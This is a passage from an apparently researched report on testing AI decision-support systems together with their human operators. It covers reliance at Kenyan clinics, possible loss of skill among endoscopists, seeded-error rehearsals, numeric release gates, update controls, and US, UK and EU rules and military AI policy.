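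Simulated patients can also distort a test of doctors. Cusacovich and colleagues used a language model to play the patients and told it to answer only the doctor's questions and volunteer no clinical reasoning. Real patients often mention things that nobody asked about, and such a remark may alert a doctor to a wrong suggestion from the AI.

### How reliance changed after launch in Kenya

Reliance can also change after a system goes live. In 2024, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced an AI assistant that checked a patient's record when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the assistant rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, although the tool barely changed. A trial in the first month would have suggested that clinicians had little interest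 in it.

A new version in January 2025 ran in the background and marked each part of a visit green, yellow or red. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could then ignore it. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). For the others it ran as a silent trial, so the researchers also knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

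At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, a problem that tests before launch had missed. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, and from March it added active support. Colleagues coached clinicians and explained the tool's strengths and limits, while managers told them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

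The table gives independent physicians' estimates, based on patient records, of how many fewer errors the clinicians with the tool made.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active support began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could have been due to chance. A rehearsal with the same clinicians but no coaching might also have made the tool seem barely worth having. The later improvement can't all be credited to the coaching, because by then the tool was faster and the clinicians had a month's practice.

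The unresolved-alert rate also measures how often clinicians comply with alerts, which is different from good judgment. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended green, so clinicians had good reason to take these alerts seriously. For tests, the figures were 29% and 31%, which suggests that red alerts were a poor guide to whether the clinician had ordered the right ones. Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they resolve encourages them to comply with both kinds.

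Better records did not clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial at 16 Kenyan facilities from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the estimate favored the AI, but the difference was not significant. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at Penda or OpenAI, had also found no significant difference when Penda followed up with patients by phone. A rehearsal scored on the quality of decisions could also give encouraging results without predicting a benefit that patients would notice.

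### Loss of skill

A rehearsal before launch tests operators whose skills developed without the AI. If using the AI weakens those skills, the operators will later be a weaker safeguard than the rehearsal suggested. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI that points out possible polyps, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

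The study could not establish that the AI caused the drop of six percentage points in three months, though such an effect would be alarming. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the patients before and after, but there may have been others. They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much doctors find. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload may explain the drop. The detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

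However, Zhou mentions an experiment that suggests a plausible mechanism. People's eyes traveled less across colonoscopy videos when an AI marked the polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marker might still look less widely when it is off.

Loss of skill could also make an AI look more useful than it is. Suppose doctors using AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. That is 7.6 percentage points above their 22.4% rate without AI after the launch, but only 1.6 points above the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether this effect has inflated the results of earlier trials, though Zhou notes that one would have to examine each trial's design to know.

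Good trial results for colonoscopy AI have not always carried over to routine use. Across 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. When Zhou's hospital tried one of these systems in routine practice for three months, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it. That trial could have missed a real benefit because it was small, but the hospital was right to check whether the result held for its own doctors.

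### Making rehearsals more like live work

Organizers can remove some of these differences. They can seed errors without announcing them and run the session for a whole shift, with telephone calls and other patients to handle. They can also make errors as rare as in live work, if they have enough operators. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 100 errors takes 10,000 recommendations, or five shifts each for 20 operators who handle 100 recommendations a shift. That is expensive, so many organizers could afford the realistic rate only for a small comparison group.

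Repeating the drill a few months after launch would show whether reliance has changed. The later session should include some cases without AI, to check whether the operators' own skills have declined. The Polish centers could detect a possible decline only because they kept doing some colonoscopies without the AI.

Measurement also has to continue in live work, where the stakes and fatigue are real. An organization can have independent experts review a sample of decisions, including ones in which the operator agreed with the AI. These experts should not see the AI's advice before they judge the case, or they may defer to it too. They will not always agree with each other. When two physicians rated the treatment in the same Penda visit on a five-point scale, their scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time.

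### Seeding errors in live work

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe. The system adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveler's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly scores are too low have to take more training.

Such tests can also make people better at the job. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare letter T among Ls, and the students missed fewer of the ordinary targets when the session included extra known targets with feedback. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra targets were of that kind. Seeding wrong doses might therefore make doctors more alert to wrong doses without helping them notice advice meant for another patient. In that case, their score on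 seeded errors would overstate how well they catch other errors. Seeding can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which false alarms rose with bursts of frequent targets.

Planting fake errors in live work is more dangerous in a hospital than in airport screening, because a fake dose could kill a patient, while a fake gun in an X-ray image only delays a traveler slightly. Suppose a hospital plants an error in one of every 100 recommendations, doctors accept 20% of these errors, and the pharmacy's block on those orders fails once in 1,000 times. Among 100,000 recommendations, doctors would accept 200 of the 1,000 planted errors, and there would be about an 18% chance that at least one reached a patient. Even if the block never failed, the patient would have to wait for the right dose, and the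 doctor would have spent time on a planted error. Doctors who discover that the hospital plants errors may also start to reject good advice.

Testing reliance by attaching false AI advice to old cases is much safer than giving false advice about current patients. A radiology department could mix past scans with known diagnoses into the day's work, attach a wrong AI reading to some of them, and reveal the test as soon as the radiologist has answered. The radiologists should agree to this in advance, without knowing when it will happen, and the department should use few old scans because each one delays a real patient's result. In intensive care, the doctor can see who is in the bed and would notice an old case. Hospitals should therefore limit deliberate errors in intensive care to the simulator, and study live reliance through the mistakes the AI makes by itself.

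## What should a system have to show before it moves to the next stage?

A gate is a condition that a system must meet before it moves to the next stage. For example, a hospital can require its doctors to catch a certain number of wrong doses planted in a simulator. It has to set that number before launch because it can't plant wrong doses in an intensive care unit. The gate is written in advance because people who have worked on a project for a year can find reasons to accept almost any result.

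The test for moving to the next stage starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The AI adviser is safe" is too vague, but a hospital can test whether doctors on one ward stop at least 70% of the unsafe doses the adviser recommends. The hospital then chooses a measure, a threshold, a minimum number of cases and how severe they must be. It also decides who will judge the results and what will happen if the system falls short.

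The right measure depends on the stage. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) matches questions to ways of using medical AI. If a silent trial reveals poor accuracy or too many alerts, the hospital can recalibrate the model, change the alert threshold or postpone the launch. Once clinicians see the output, the hospital has to test whether care improves by comparing it with care without the AI.

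A performance measure that works in a silent trial can mislead after launch. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. In a silent trial, 40% of its flags prove correct. After launch, clinicians treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 cases, so only 20% of the flags appear correct. A rule that suspends the model when this figure falls would therefore suspend a model that is helping patients.

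Evaluators need a better standard than how often the AI agrees with staff. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where the AI and human reviewers disagreed, the reviewers were wrong, so counting every disagreement as an AI error would have nearly doubled the AI's apparent error count.

The criteria for moving to the next stage should also include a remedy for each kind of failure. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies and found that monitoring was easier to act on when hospitals had linked it to corrective steps. Somebody has to be responsible for those steps. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, warn that a team that dissolves when its study ends leaves its model with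 no owner.

### A gate for a dosing adviser

Suppose a hospital has run a sepsis dosing adviser silently and in a simulator, and wants to start a staged release on one ward. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| What the gate tests | Claim | Evidence | Threshold | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy | Fewer than 2% of its doses are unsafe | One recommendation for each of 1,000 patients in the silent trial | At most 12 unsafe | Repair, then a new silent trial |
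| Doctors' detection of errors | They stop at least 70% of unsafe doses | 20 doctors, 7 seeded errors each (140 responses) | At least 112 stopped (80%) | New screen or training, then a rehearsal with new errors |
| Doctors' use of good advice | They stop no more than 25% of sound doses | The same doctors, 28 sound doses each (560 responses) | At most 20% stopped | The same |

If 2% of the adviser's doses were unsafe, 1,000 recommendations would include 20 unsafe ones on average, and the chance of 12 or fewer would be about 4%. If the true rate were 1%, the adviser would meet that limit of 12 about four times in five. By the rule of three, 150 recommendations with no unsafe dose would also support the claim that the rate is below 2%, but an adviser with a 1% rate would pass that test only 22% of the time.

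Two specialists judge each dose without knowing whether the AI or the treating doctor chose it, and a third settles disagreements. Their judgments also show how often doctors choose unsafe doses without the AI. If the specialists think one of the AI's doses would probably have killed the patient, the launch stops until someone has explained and fixed the fault, even if the total is below 12.

The seven seeded errors come from the silent trial. If all 140 responses were independent, 108 stopped doses would be enough to support the 70% claim. The gate requires 112 because responses from the same doctor tend to be similar.

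The group could reach this threshold of 112 even if 16 doctors caught every error and four caught none, so the hospital should also look at individual scores. It should not treat those scores as final, because even if every doctor would catch 80% of errors in the long run, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 20 would catch three or fewer out of seven. A doctor with a low score should get more practice and a second test.

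Suppose the adviser passes the first part with ten unsafe doses, and the doctors pass the third by stopping only 15% of sound doses. But the doctors stop only 56 of the 140 unsafe doses, or 40%. If unsafe doses were as rare as in the silent trial, the doctors would respond correctly to 84.6% of all recommendations. Stopping 80% of unsafe doses would raise that figure only to 85.0%, but it would reduce the number of unsafe doses let through from 60 to 20 in every 10,000 recommendations. With separate thresholds, the adviser goes back to rehearsal even if the average is high.

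The hospital should also record every attempt. If an adviser that should fail has a 4% chance of passing each time, it has nearly a one in five chance of passing at least once in five tries. A second attempt should follow a real change and use new cases.

A command post could set a similar test for an AI adviser that labels aircraft. The test would need separate limits for friendly aircraft labeled hostile and hostile aircraft labeled friendly, because a low total error count could still include a dangerous number of either. Crews would also have to catch deliberately planted errors of both kinds while the radio was busy.

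### After an update

These test results apply to the combination of model, instructions, screen, users and cases tested. Changing one of these can invalidate some of the evidence without affecting the rest.

| Change | Evidence about the AI | Evidence about operators |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Repeat | Repeat if the errors are of a different kind or the advice is more persuasive |
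| New screen or explanations | Keep, if the advice is the same | Repeat |
| New users | Keep, unless they enter information differently | Repeat with a sample of them |
| New hospital, patients or enemy | Repeat | Repeat if the staff, workload or errors differ |

An update can improve the AI and still make the team worse. Suppose the old adviser makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations and doctors, who have learned its habits, catch eight. The new one makes six errors, but they are unfamiliar, so doctors catch only three. Uncaught errors rise from two to three.

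Repeating every stage after an update would be safest, but a silent trial can take months, and a developer may release several updates in that time. A quicker option is a regression set, a fixed collection of cases, including all known failures, that every new version must handle. It can run overnight and is good at showing whether an old fault has returned, but it is much weaker at detecting new ones. If an update introduces an error that affects one case in 1,000, a set of 300 typical cases has only about a 26% chance of including an affected case. Developers may also tune the system to cases they know, so the hospital should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

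A third option is to agree on permitted changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the dosing adviser might allow retraining on data from recent adult patients if the new version passes the accuracy test, while use in children would need a new application.

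Humans can still control updates under such a plan. Longo and colleagues report that experts discourage unsupervised retraining in healthcare, because a model that adapts by itself may change its behavior in ways nobody has checked. A hospital could add its own rule that any change to the screen or the type of advice requires a new rehearsal with doctors.

### What current rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) comes closest to requiring that operators and the system together prove ready for the next stage. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. After initial operational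 testing, further changes must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work, and a substantially different version needs a new senior review. But the directive sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors operators must catch.

It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which probably includes most planning aids and command-post advisers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software and people that leads to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous by policy alone. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and tests in which a person chose the targets would not show how a weapon would perform if the policy changed and it chose them itself.

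The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends evaluating autonomous systems repeatedly as their abilities grow.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed on September 3, but no new version seems to be public as of early December. The memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days, plans for an AI test range, and a training curriculum that covers AI's limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress is working on rules too.

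Britain's main policy for military AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, version 1.1, from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight". That standard could justify a rehearsal with deliberately planted errors, but a commander couldn't work out a passing score from the phrase alone.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used only for military purposes. For civilian systems, it provides for regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. It also allows some high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, to be tested in real conditions outside a sandbox. The developer needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people affected. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to disregard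 or reverse the AI's decisions. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but a developer can meet that requirement without measuring how many errors the overseers catch. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements, so the dates may have changed.

Two other schemes are voluntary. The AI Airlock, which the UK medicines regulator opened in 2024, is a sandbox where companies and regulators work out what evidence a new kind of medical AI needs. Taking part does not amount to approval. Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies, describe the users, how easy the system was to use, how users' performance changed with practice, and when and why they departed from the system's advice. The guideline is the most useful of these texts for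 designing a rehearsal with doctors, but a study can comply with it even if the system performed badly.

| Rule | Applies to | Evidence about operators |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapon systems | Required: proof of training, and a demonstration for weapons that need senior review |
| JSP 936 | British military AI | Oversight must be appropriate |
| EU AI Act | Civilian AI, mainly high-risk systems | Requires oversight, but no test of how many errors people catch |
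| AI Airlock | Selected medical AI in the UK | Depends on the product |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical studies | Researchers should report it, with no pass mark |

### The cost of waiting

McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory for medical AI. By contrast, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. It argues in its January 2026 AI strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the military to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes such barriers as "operational risks" in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

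Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's memorandum to warn about a hasty revision of Directive 3000.09. He fears that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a poorly tested system into causing such an incident. He also asked about software that gives targeting advice, which the directive may not cover.

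Either side can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose a hospital's AI adviser would prevent two deaths a month, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 30 patients before anyone noticed. Three months of testing that was certain to find the fault would prevent three deaths on average, but six patients would die because of the delay. If the chance of a fault were 30%, the same testing would prevent nine deaths on average, which is more than the six caused by the delay. One month of equally good testing would be worthwhile even at 10%, because it would prevent three deaths on average and the delay would cause two.

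Delay loses those six lives only if the adviser works, which is often what the test is meant to establish. Obstacles other than testing also keep useful AI from patients. Longo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of AI studies in Britain's National Health Service lead to routine use, and they blame poor data systems, organization and regulation more than the algorithms.

Some problems are discovered only in live use. The Kenyan clinics, for example, learned after launch that their AI assistant slowed down under heavy use. But people learn little from live use about errors that nobody records. The Pentagon's strategy calls for measuring usage and effect on the mission, but usage can rise because operators have stopped checking the advice.

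A 30-day deadline still leaves time for the most informative tests. An organization could run a regression set overnight and have 20 operators judge 35 cases each within a few days. It could then begin a silent trial while a few units used the system under close supervision. Reviewing the silent trial would probably take the longest. In the dosing example, if two specialists each reviewed all 2,000 doses, half of them chosen by doctors, at five minutes per dose, they would need about 330 hours in total.

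In an emergency, an organization may have to skip a stage. Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days why it granted a waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. A hospital could copy this arrangement and add an end date, after which it would turn the system off unless the system had passed the skipped test.

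### When an exercise becomes a demonstration

The Pentagon's strategy makes it tempting to treat a test as a demonstration, which is meant to succeed. Its leading AI projects must demonstrate progress every month, and users must give a first demonstration within six months. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Future money for AI tools will depend mainly on usage and mission impact, so a commander who reports that soldiers rightly ignored a tool could hurt its funding. The strategy also praises failure as a way to learn and orders criteria for robust experiments, but the financial incentives work against both.

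Organizers can reduce the pressure by labeling each event in advance as training, a test or a demonstration, and by not counting demonstrations towards a gate. They can also give the decision to people whose budgets and promotions do not depend on the result. These judges should approve the threshold before the event, choose the seeded errors and see the results of every attempt, including abandoned ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* similarly argues that the value of a standard depends on how well it can be verified.

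The Pentagon already has an independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the testing was realistic enough. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. A smaller office can examine fewer systems or spend less time on each, while the number of AI updates is growing.

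Independent judges can also be too cautious, because people will blame them for an accident in a system they passed but rarely for the harm done while a good system waited. It would help to give them a fixed deadline and require them to estimate the harm from delay as well as the risk of failure. If they miss the deadline, the system should stay at its current stage and the judges should have to explain the delay, since automatic promotion would reward a developer for handing over the evidence late.
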